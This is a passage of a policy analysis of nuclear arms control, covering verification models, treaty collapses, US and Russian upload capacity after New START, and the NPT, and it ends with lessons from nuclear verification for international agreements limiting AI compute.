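| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that did not produce the weapon | 0.3 or 0.7 |
| k | Cost to B of one round of arming | 0.1 |
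| W | What B can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon | 7 |
| V | What B gets if the deal ends before it has the weapon | 3 |
| U | What A gets if the deal ends before B has the weapon | 6 |
| S | Surplus from the deal: 1 ÷ (1 − δ) − U − V | 1 |

Each round is worth 1 in total. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the rounds together are worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. If the deal ends, A gets 6 and B gets 3, so conflict destroys the remaining 1. This surplus is the most A can offer B as a reward for keeping its promise.

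The left side of the condition is what B risks by cheating. B loses its reward if it fails to get the weapon and A detects the attempt, or if it succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then finds out. The right side is B's expected gain, which is the chance of getting the weapon times the benefit of having it (W − V, or 4), minus the cost of trying.

In the example, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4, or 0.62. If A detects 30 percent of failed attempts, the left side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) × 1, or about 0.40, so B does better by cheating and no deal is possible. If A detects 70 percent, the left side rises to about 0.68, and B does better by keeping its promise. The two sides are equal when A detects about 61 percent.

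The required level of detection depends on how much the weapon is worth. If its benefit to B were 3 instead of 4, A would need to detect only about 36 percent of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman infer that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few extra warheads matter less to a country that already has a hundred.

### How inspections can make a deal impossible

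Suppose country A's own intelligence detects only 30 percent of country B's failed attempts to build a weapon. B could raise that figure to 70 percent by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned nothing else of military value, both countries would be better off, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two would always make a deal, however tempting the weapon.

That conclusion depends on B being unable to achieve much before A can react. If the chance of success in each round were 0.3 instead of 0.2, even perfect detection would not deter B in this example, because B would too often have the weapon before A could respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short enough to prevent this.

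Real inspectors also see where bases are, how well soldiers guard them and what other weapons they hold. A can use this information to do better in a conflict, at B's expense. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, Proposition 3 adds a second condition. The deal must give A at least what it could get by attacking with the inspectors' information, and B at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm.

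In the example, expelling the inspectors and arming is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3), or 3.32, to B. Suppose that inspections raise what A can expect from a conflict from 6 to 6.2 and lower what B can expect by the same amount. The current round is worth 1, and A's option of attacking in the next round is worth 0.9 × 6.2, or 5.58. Adding B's 3.32 gives 9.90, just within the total of 10, and a 70 percent detection rate is still enough to deter cheating. The deal fails if inspections raise A's prospects above about 6.31. At 6.5, for example, the sum is 10.17, so no division can satisfy both states, even though both would be better off with the deal.

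A state's refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence that it is cheating. In the model in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, a state without a deal keeps inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming, because it wants to protect its other secrets.

### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The first is the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used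 inspection visits to contact plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss how admitting inspectors could endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

This is good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That is doubtful, because Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, with access to the palaces, and the United States still invaded four months later. Proof that a regime has disarmed may not satisfy a government that wants to remove it.

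Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections to keep watch on Germany. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors might reveal that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that inspections would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

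A proposed freeze on missile forces failed in 1964, but the SALT talks succeeded eight years later, after satellites had improved enough to count launchers. Intermediate-range missiles were small and mobile, so a ban on them required inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles opened far fewer sites to inspection. At the one Soviet missile factory under continuous watch, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

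The Soviet change of mind is harder to interpret. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leadership had changed since 1983, but the military still had much the same secrets to hide. How severe the trade-off seems may therefore depend partly on politics, in which case the trade-off cannot fully replace political explanations.

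These cases also provide little evidence about why treaties end. In the model, a deal that works in one round will work in every later one unless something outside the model changes, such as the technology or what a government wants. Battleships had not become harder to count when Germany and Japan abandoned the naval treaties. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the two countries left after political changes at home.

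### Can political upheaval help?

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) examines the politics that the model leaves out. Vaynman, a political scientist who advised the State Department's arms control bureau from 2022 to 2024, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her definition is broad and includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies.

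She argues that agreements become more likely when a change of leader, a new cabinet or mass protests make a state's future policy harder to predict. Uncertainty is greatest when a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, and low when the government is 90 percent sure either way.

Suppose a government gains 3 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 5 if the rival cheats, and intrusive inspections would cut the loss to 1. If it is 90 percent sure the rival will cheat, it expects to lose 0.6 even with inspections (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1), so it refuses. If upheaval in the rival's government lowers that estimate to 50 percent, it expects to gain 1 with inspections but lose 1 without them, so it takes the risk only with strict monitoring. Vaynman calls this pathway "risking". In the other pathway, "hedging", states that had trusted each other without a written agreement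 become less sure of each other and sign one with light monitoring.

The book grew out of Vaynman's (2014) doctoral dissertation, which compared pairs of rival states between 1816 and 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest were both linked to a higher chance of an agreement, after she controlled for other influences. But the link may not be due entirely to uncertainty, since new leaders sometimes want different things.

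The same difficulty affects her main case, the INF Treaty. Vaynman describes a meeting on 10 September 1987 in a Miami hotel, where Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles at home, including his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The doubts were real and support her argument. But Gorbachev also made concessions that his predecessors had refused, and uncertainty about him would not have been enough to produce them.

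The book's other cases are the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and the arrival of a new governing party in Israel; the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, which followed changes of government in both countries; and the 2015 Iran deal, which followed Iran's 2013 election. The Egyptian–Israeli treaty is still in force, but India and Pakistan were fighting in the mountains of Kashmir within months of the Lahore Declaration. The conditions that help governments sign an agreement evidently do not determine how long it will last.

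### Which theory predicts the collapses?

The table checks three of the theories against five recent breakdowns. Gray's theory fits a breakdown if hostility between the parties explains it. Maurer's fits if a group that had supported the agreement, or whose support it needed, turned against it.

| Breakdown | Gray: hostility | Maurer: lost support | Coe and Vaynman: exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
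| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Poor fit: relations were fairly good | Good fit: American supporters of advantage wanted to build defences | Poor fit: satellites did the checking |
| Iran deal, 2018 | Partial fit: the parties were hostile, but Iran was keeping to the main limits | Good fit: most senators had opposed it from the start | Poor fit: inspectors could check the main limits |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | Good fit: Russia broke it | Good fit: some American officials wanted missiles to counter China | Partial fit: secrecy hampered the dispute, but the United States had already detected the missile |
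| New START inspections, 2022–23 | Good fit: the war in Ukraine | Partial fit: Russia hoped to gain leverage | Good fit: Ukraine was attacking bases open to inspection |
| New START limits, 2026 | Partial fit: Russia offered to keep them | Good fit: American officials wanted freedom to respond to China | Poor fit: satellites could still detect a large excess |

Gray's theory predicts that agreements between enemies will fail, but not when. New START survived Russia's annexation of Crimea, and the United States and Russia both met its limits four years later. The ABM Treaty is not clear evidence for or against his theory, because he could argue that the two countries were on good terms and no longer needed it. Dodge's version predicts more specifically that the authoritarian side will cheat while the democracy complies. That happened with the INF Treaty but not with the ABM Treaty or the Iran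 deal.

Maurer's account best fits how the treaties ended. In 2018, before New START broke down, he wrote that an agreement is unlikely to last once it serves too few purposes and leaders lose faith in arms control. But this prediction is so loose that almost any withdrawal would seem to confirm it, since a government that leaves a treaty has by definition stopped supporting it. To use it as a forecast, an analyst would have to identify the groups whose support a treaty needs and track their views before anyone proposes leaving.

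Vaynman's theory is about the signing of agreements, and she does not test statistically what ends them. Upheaval could plausibly lead states both to sign agreements and to leave them. Bush and Trump made all the American withdrawals in this period, and each had succeeded a president of the other party. Russia's suspensions do not fit that pattern, because Putin was in power for all of them.

Coe and Vaynman mainly explain why arms control agreements are rare and why so many do without inspections. Their model also accounts for part of New START's decline. When the war in Ukraine made inspections more dangerous for Russia, Russia stopped them but kept promising to observe the limits, which satellites could partly check. In the model's terms, this turned a deal with inspections into one without them, which lasted three more years. The model does not explain why the United States then let the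 limits expire, because it includes only two states and the American objection was largely about a third, China.

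## Did the treaties restrain the arsenals, and what restrains them now?

If Gray was right that treaties between enemies restrain very little, losing them should not matter much. Supporters of arms control credit the treaties with much of the fall in warheads since the 1980s. Knox (2026) writes in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that treaties allowed the United States and Russia to make enormous cuts. Knox wrote the report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favours arms control. Sceptics reply that both governments wanted smaller arsenals anyway and that the treaties only recorded this.

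### Cuts with and without treaties

The American record is good evidence for the sceptics' view. Declassified US government figures show that the country's stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and fell to about 22,000 by 1989, before any treaty required either side to cut warheads. The stockpile fell by about half between 2001 and 2009, from about 10,500 to about 5,100. The 2002 treaty covered only deployed strategic warheads, so it did not require the United States to retire anything in storage. The Soviet stockpile grew throughout the SALT years and peaked at about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

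The presidential initiatives of 1991 were faster than any treaty. That August, a failed coup in Moscow made American officials fear that the Soviet government might lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons, which were spread across several republics. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate and would have required inspectors to count artillery shells and bombs in bunkers. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev made similar promises on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, extended them in January 1992.

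Both countries have since moved away from parts of those pledges. Russia still assigns nuclear warheads to ground-launched missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy. But Russia's non-strategic arsenal kept shrinking long after 1991, even though no treaty limited it. It fell by about a third in the decade before 2018. Many of these weapons were old, and Russia replaced them with fewer new ones.

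However, the treaties are better judged by whether governments held back on the weapons each one covered than by the total number of warheads, which no treaty limited. By that test, the INF Treaty worked fairly well. The missiles it banned disappeared from the US and Russian arsenals for about a quarter of a century. Both countries fielded new ones within a few years of the treaty's end, although Russia had already started while the treaty was in force, in violation of it.

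New START had a smaller effect. When it entered into force in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the limit of 1,550, and the United States declared 1,800. The treaty therefore required only the United States to cut its deployed warheads. But it probably kept Russia from deploying more. Russia has since replaced many single-warhead missiles with the Yars, which can carry three, and the Bulletin estimates that Russia put fewer warheads on some of its other missiles to stay under the limit.

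The ABM Treaty is harder to judge. It allowed each side 100 interceptors, yet twenty years after leaving it, the United States had only 44 to defend against intercontinental missiles. The treaty did prevent the United States from defending its whole territory, but cost and technical difficulty evidently limited the number of interceptors more than the treaty did.

Knox's claim that treaties "allowed" the cuts is easier to defend than the stronger claim that they caused them. A government takes less of a risk in retiring its own missiles when it can inspect its rival's. Still, the treaties explain only a modest part of the fall in total stockpiles, and more of why so many American and Russian missiles now carry fewer warheads than they could.

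### How many warheads could each side add?

Published missile loadings show roughly how many more warheads American missiles could carry. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each. The Federation of American Scientists says about half of them could carry three, so a full load would be about 800 (200 × 3 + 200 × 1). A Trident missile on an American submarine can hold eight warheads but usually carries four or five. The United States has said it will deploy no more than 240 Tridents, which could hold 1,920 warheads (240 × 8). Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about that many warheads for them.

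Russia has 13 missile submarines, and the Bulletin assumes that two are in maintenance at any time. The other 11 carry 16 missiles each, which makes 704 warheads at four per missile. Seven of the 11 are newer Borei submarines, whose missiles can carry six warheads instead of four, so Russia could add 7 × 16 × 2, or 224. On land, Russia has about 207 Yars missiles that can carry three warheads each, about 40 old SS-18s that can carry ten each, and about 77 other missiles that carry one each. Together these land-based missiles could carry just under 1,100 warheads, compared with about 892 now.

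The table combines Knox's American figures with the Bulletin's Russian ones.

| Force | United States: deployed → possible | Russia: deployed → possible | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 → 780 (+480) | 200 → 586 (+386) | Days to weeks |
| Submarines | 970 → 1,920 (+950) | 704 → 928 (+224) | Months |
| Land-based missiles | 400 → 800 (+400) | 892 → 1,092 (+200) | Several years |
| Total | 1,670 → 3,500 (+1,830) | 1,796 → 2,606 (+810) | |

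Bombers are the fastest to arm because crews only have to move weapons from storage to an air base. Submarines have to return to port in turn, which would take about six months for the American fleet. For land-based missiles, crews have to open the silos one at a time.

New START would have permitted all the extra bomber weapons, since it counted each bomber as one warhead. On missiles alone, the United States could add 1,350 warheads and Russia 424. This difference helps explain why Putin wanted to keep the limits. It also casts doubt on Gottemoeller's warning that Russia could quickly pull ahead, unless Russia has many more spare warheads than most outsiders think. Knox notes that a few analysts put Russia's potential thousands higher, and her own figure, from 2025 estimates, was 1,114. The Bulletin's figure is lower, but nobody outside Russia has seen official data since 2022.

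Neither country is likely to load everything it can. A submarine whose missiles all carried eight warheads could not fire only a few warheads at a small target. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers an increase of 400 to 500 warheads realistic for American submarines, about half the maximum. Putting live weapons on bombers would make accidents and theft more likely. If the United States loaded its forces fully, it would also use up its entire strategic reserve, which it keeps partly in case one type of warhead turns out to be faulty.

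The United States could also reopen the four launch tubes it closed on each submarine to comply with New START, and Congress provided $62 million for this work from March 2026. This would not raise the maximum in the table, because the tubes already open could hold 2,240 warheads, more than the United States has for them. It would let the navy spread its warheads over more missiles.

### What slows a build-up

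Building new weapons is much slower than adding stored warheads to existing missiles. Planners had assumed that the Sentinel missile, which will replace the Minuteman, could use the old silos and copper cables, but the Air Force now has to rebuild the silos and replace more than 7,500 miles of cable. It expects to field the first missiles in the early 2030s (Losey 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM* reports that the first Columbia-class submarine is about 17 months late and that the navy plans to keep some Ohio-class boats in service longer to fill the gap. Sentinel's estimated cost was $141 billion by 2024, and the Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces as a whole to cost $946 billion between 2025 and 2034.

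Warhead production is another obstacle. Congress told the government to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, but the government will miss that date. Even at 80 a year, making new cores to replace a used-up reserve of 1,830 warheads would take about 23 years, though the United States could reuse some parts from retired weapons. Knox cites a 2019 American intelligence estimate that Russia could process thousands of warheads a year. If that is still true, the American lead in spare warheads would not last long in an arms race.

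Russia's weapons programmes are also delayed. At one missile base it has been loading only about two new Yars missiles into silos each year, and a Borei submarine takes about eight years to build. The defence ministry expected four new or rebuilt Tu-160 bombers in 2025 and had received two by early January 2026. The Bulletin suspects that the war in Ukraine has taken up factory capacity.

These delays could even encourage uploading. The Air Force calculated in 2020 that a three-year delay to Sentinel might leave about 85 fewer land-based missiles on alert, and Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon could respond by putting more warheads on the rest.

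### The first ten months

By early December 2026, ten months after New START expired, no public evidence had emerged that Russia or the United States had uploaded warheads. In March the Bulletin judged that Russia appeared to be below the old limits. This is limited evidence of restraint, because satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, and the most detailed independent estimates date from February and March, when any upload of submarines would barely have begun. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that a June report found both stockpiles fairly stable, but that report described 2025, when the treaty was still in force.

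American plans are mixed. Congress authorised the Air Force to make its conventional B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again within 30 days of New START's expiry, but by February the Air Force had not confirmed that it would. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported that Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, has argued for more Columbia-class submarines. In *Expiration of New START Offers Chance for U.S. To Revamp Nuclear Posture* (2026), FDD, a Washington research group that takes a hard line on Russia and China, urged the government to use the expiry to strengthen its forces.

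A Pentagon review of nuclear strategy may reduce the pressure for more strategic warheads. NBC News reported on 5 August that the review, led by Correll and Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, would give less weight to damage limitation, which means destroying enemy weapons before launch. Damage limitation adds to the pressure because each new Chinese silo becomes another target. Colby said at a conference the same day that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other. In 2024 a Biden administration official had warned that the United States might need a larger deployed force in the coming years.

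The same review would expand options for using nuclear weapons on a small scale in a regional war. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) welcomes the chance to avoid a strategic arms race but warns that the United States could come to rely on threats to use nuclear weapons first. Supporters of a bigger arsenal object because they think an enemy will believe a threat of small-scale nuclear use only if the United States would also win a large exchange. The review was still in progress when these reports appeared, so it is evidence of what some senior officials want but not yet of a policy.

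Russian officials blame Washington for the lack of limits. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said the United States had let New START expire because it wanted to use its upload capacity, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. His suspicion is reasonable, but American officials also had other reasons, above all China. In August, when the "handshake" deal reported in February would have run out, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described two countries without arms control or talks. On 20 October Ryabkov said Russia did not see the conditions for resuming an arms control dialogue with the United States, RIA Novosti reported.

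Russia's restraint may have a time limit. Putin's original offer covered one year, and he said Russia would then decide whether to continue, so he could reconsider in February 2027. The two governments could make that decision easier by exchanging data again. *Life after New START*, on the russianforces blog, says they could do this without a treaty, whereas inspections need one, mostly to give the inspectors legal immunity. It says Russia would probably refuse, but that the United States should ask.

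### What the three presidents promised in Shenzhen

The declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued on 19 November 2026 has four short points, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The three countries promised to reform the United Nations and planned to produce more refined fuel. They agreed that international courts must not abuse their jurisdiction and stressed the immunity of state officials. In the last point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

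The declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention warhead limits, uploading, nuclear tests, treaty negotiations, or the wars in Ukraine and Iran. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts the omission of the wars with the statement from the 1987 Reagan–Gorbachev summit, which at least named Afghanistan.

The three governments described the result differently. Trump rated the summit 12 on a scale of zero to ten. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, Reuters reported. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of a "new paradigm" for relations among the three and said officials would stay in contact. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, with the United States alone or among all three countries. He said three-way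 meetings of the leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant. He also thought it would be rash to consider only nuclear weapons in questions of stability when countries were developing new kinds of arms.

Western critics were harsh. Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, pointed out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had signed a stronger statement in 2022, which also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five have talked regularly about nuclear matters since 2010 but have not agreed on any limits. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to upload additional warheads.

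He is right that the text is weak, but it may contain one small change. In April a Chinese official said China had "no interest" in the multilateral dialogue on arms control and strategic stability that the United States was proposing. Seven months later Xi promised a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. The promise fits China's position that it will discuss risks but not the size of its arsenal, so it brings limits no closer. It could still lead to practical steps such as notices of missile launches, which China has so far refused to agree on with the United States.

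### Why some agreements have lasted

Two days before the summit, the United States launched an unarmed Minuteman III from California. The Air Force said the test had been "scheduled years ago" (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). Because of tests like this, a 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The agreement stayed in force when Russia suspended New START, and it has outlasted the treaties that limited those missiles. Washington and Moscow also still have the hotline they set up in 1963, after messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

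If Russia stopped sending launch notices, the United States would still have a good reason to send its own, because a Russian officer who mistook a test for an attack could start a war. But the United States would gain little by staying below a limit on missiles that Russia had exceeded. Launch notices also reveal few secrets, require no inspectors and do not become outdated when one side's arsenal grows.

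Other rivals have kept similar arrangements. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack those sites, even though they have fought several times since. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of missile launches. But these agreements last partly because they require so little that a government could double its arsenal without violating any of them.

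### The NPT and its failed conferences

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is far more demanding for most of its members, who give up nuclear weapons altogether, yet it has lasted since 1970. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan gave those countries less need for their own weapons, and many other countries never wanted any. But the treaty does give each member some assurance about its neighbours, because inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The great powers also share an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small, even when they agree on little else.

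Every five years or so the members meet to review how the treaty is working. They normally try to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single government can block it. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia refused to accept references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

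The dispute over Iran was the main obstacle in 2026, but Russia also wanted to delete a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons, which angered South Korea. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, revised the draft four times and then chose not to put it forward because he could see it would fail. The United States proposed saving the part on improving future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

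The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed after the conference that the treaty's legal obligations remained in place. Earlier reviews had also failed, in 1980, 1990 and 2005. A successful conference is also weak evidence that the treaty restrains arsenals. In 1985 the members agreed on a document when the world's arsenals were close to their peak, and both superpowers kept building.

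The content of the 2026 draft is more worrying than the failure to adopt it. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed on almost everything else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Early versions had called for a successor to New START and criticised the expansion of arsenals, but the last version asked only for "constructive dialogue". Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty partly in return for a promise of disarmament, and many of them think the nuclear powers are no longer keeping it. If some decided that the bargain was no longer worthwhile, the treaty could fail even if a conference succeeded. So far, all but North Korea have stayed in the treaty despite their complaints.

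## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

People who want to limit artificial intelligence have borrowed ideas from nuclear history: the inspection of civilian reactors under the NPT, the counting rules in New START, and the deterrence that nuclear powers practice without a treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some of these ideas fit AI much better than others.

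### What researchers take from nuclear history

The most familiar proposal is an international agency for AI, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards and check that countries follow them. Most works that discuss it also explain why simply copying the IAEA would not work. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to track than uranium, and private companies lead AI research. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the destructive power of the atomic bomb was clear after Hiroshima.

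In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

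Other researchers suggest that governments could try to control AI chips as they control nuclear material. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced AI model requires thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. The parallel has limits, since chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. A developer can also publish a trained model for anyone to use, which has no equivalent in nuclear weapons.

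Deterrence has an AI version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this idea, a country would hold back from trying to dominate others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. This requires no treaty, but it works only if rivals can recognise such an attempt in time and sabotage it without starting a war.

Researchers who propose institutions or treaties repeatedly discuss verification, and many conclude that chips would be easier to check than software. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because it supplies concepts, shows what to avoid and makes ambitious plans easier to discuss. That is a fair defence of the research, but it helps a negotiator less, since knowing why an IAEA for AI would fail does not show that anything else would work.

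### Two questions to ask about any technology

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies a more precise test to AI. The test comes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask two questions about a technology with both military and civilian uses.

Two properties of a technology help explain why the transparency–security trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model is worse for some weapons than for others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the two versions develop along separate paths, how armed forces deploy theirs, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the two uses look alike, and that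 access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Several changed over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; early satellites | Agreements, some without any inspections |
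| Easy to tell apart | Many uses | 16 | Warships, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, checked by intelligence or by tightly limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Few uses | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or narrow bans |
| Hard to tell apart | Many uses | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no system of verification |

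The pattern supports the theory, but only five cases fall in the worst group, and the two researchers rated the cases themselves after the outcomes were known.

A technology can become easier to limit as it changes, as missiles did once they were placed in silos. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of the 1964 missile freeze and the later success of the SALT talks to improvements in satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets also changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and military missiles, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. The two explanations are compatible, because satellites could distinguish missiles from space rockets only if the two looked different or were kept in different places.

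Biological weapons are the opposite case. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and that the factory around it may hold valuable trade secrets unrelated to weapons. He adds that ordinary political disputes, including those over export controls and research into defences, also helped defeat the talks on verifying the biological weapons ban.

Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and fermenters. A data centre with thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial site that needs a lot of power and cooling, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Hickey finds military and civilian purposes hard to separate at every stage he examines: the inputs to AI models, the models' capabilities, the products built on them and how organisations deploy those products. He considers computing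 power the most promising thing to monitor.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the worst group for arms control. They are extrapolating, because their study left out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. Whether they are right also depends on what an agreement limits. To enforce a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to find out what a model is for, and a model that answers customers' questions could also analyse intelligence. A limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would apply whatever the model's purpose, so inspectors would only have to tell a large training run from other work on the same chips. That is still difficult, and inspectors would still need access to buildings that hold other people's secrets.

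### An early case for optimism

The first detailed study of what nuclear verification implies for AI reached a hopeful conclusion. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined the NPT's inspections, the American and Russian missile treaties, and the test bans. The strongest verification system in each group had no known major failure, though earlier systems had done worse. The IAEA at first concentrated on facilities that countries declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in a secret programme that used buildings next to the inspected ones. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency obtained wider powers in many countries.

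This record is somewhat less impressive than it sounds. Baker acknowledges that neither Washington nor Moscow is widely believed to have attempted a large secret build-up, so nobody knows whether the checks would have caught one. American intelligence did detect the 9M729, but the INF Treaty collapsed anyway.

Baker proposed that AI chips contain mechanisms, such as a secure log of their activity, that would let inspectors check how their owners had used them. He thought that verifying rules on large training runs could become about as hard as problems that governments had already solved for nuclear weapons, and called this "qualified optimism". It depended on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system early so that they could expand it when they had the political will, as they had done with the IAEA.

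By late 2026 neither preparation was complete, but researchers understood the problem much better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared computing was what its owner said it was from checking that nobody is hiding other computing. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, external devices that record network traffic, external devices that record physical signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until there is much more research.

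### What inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms for monitoring or enforcing rules on AI. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are among the least developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise found that most methods needed years of work. The table draws mainly on three studies, including these two.

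| What to check | How | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Inspectors count chips at declared sites; a registry follows new ones from the factory | Inspections possible now; a registry fairly soon | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, company documents | In use now | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Declared training runs | Compare records with the capacity of the chips; rerun samples of the work | Needs research | A computing facility that both sides trust |
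| Hardware that reports its own use | Meters or secure processors in or beside the chips | Needs years of research and then wide adoption | Protection against a government that has the chips in its hands |

Chip inventories are the most promising starting point because few companies can make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

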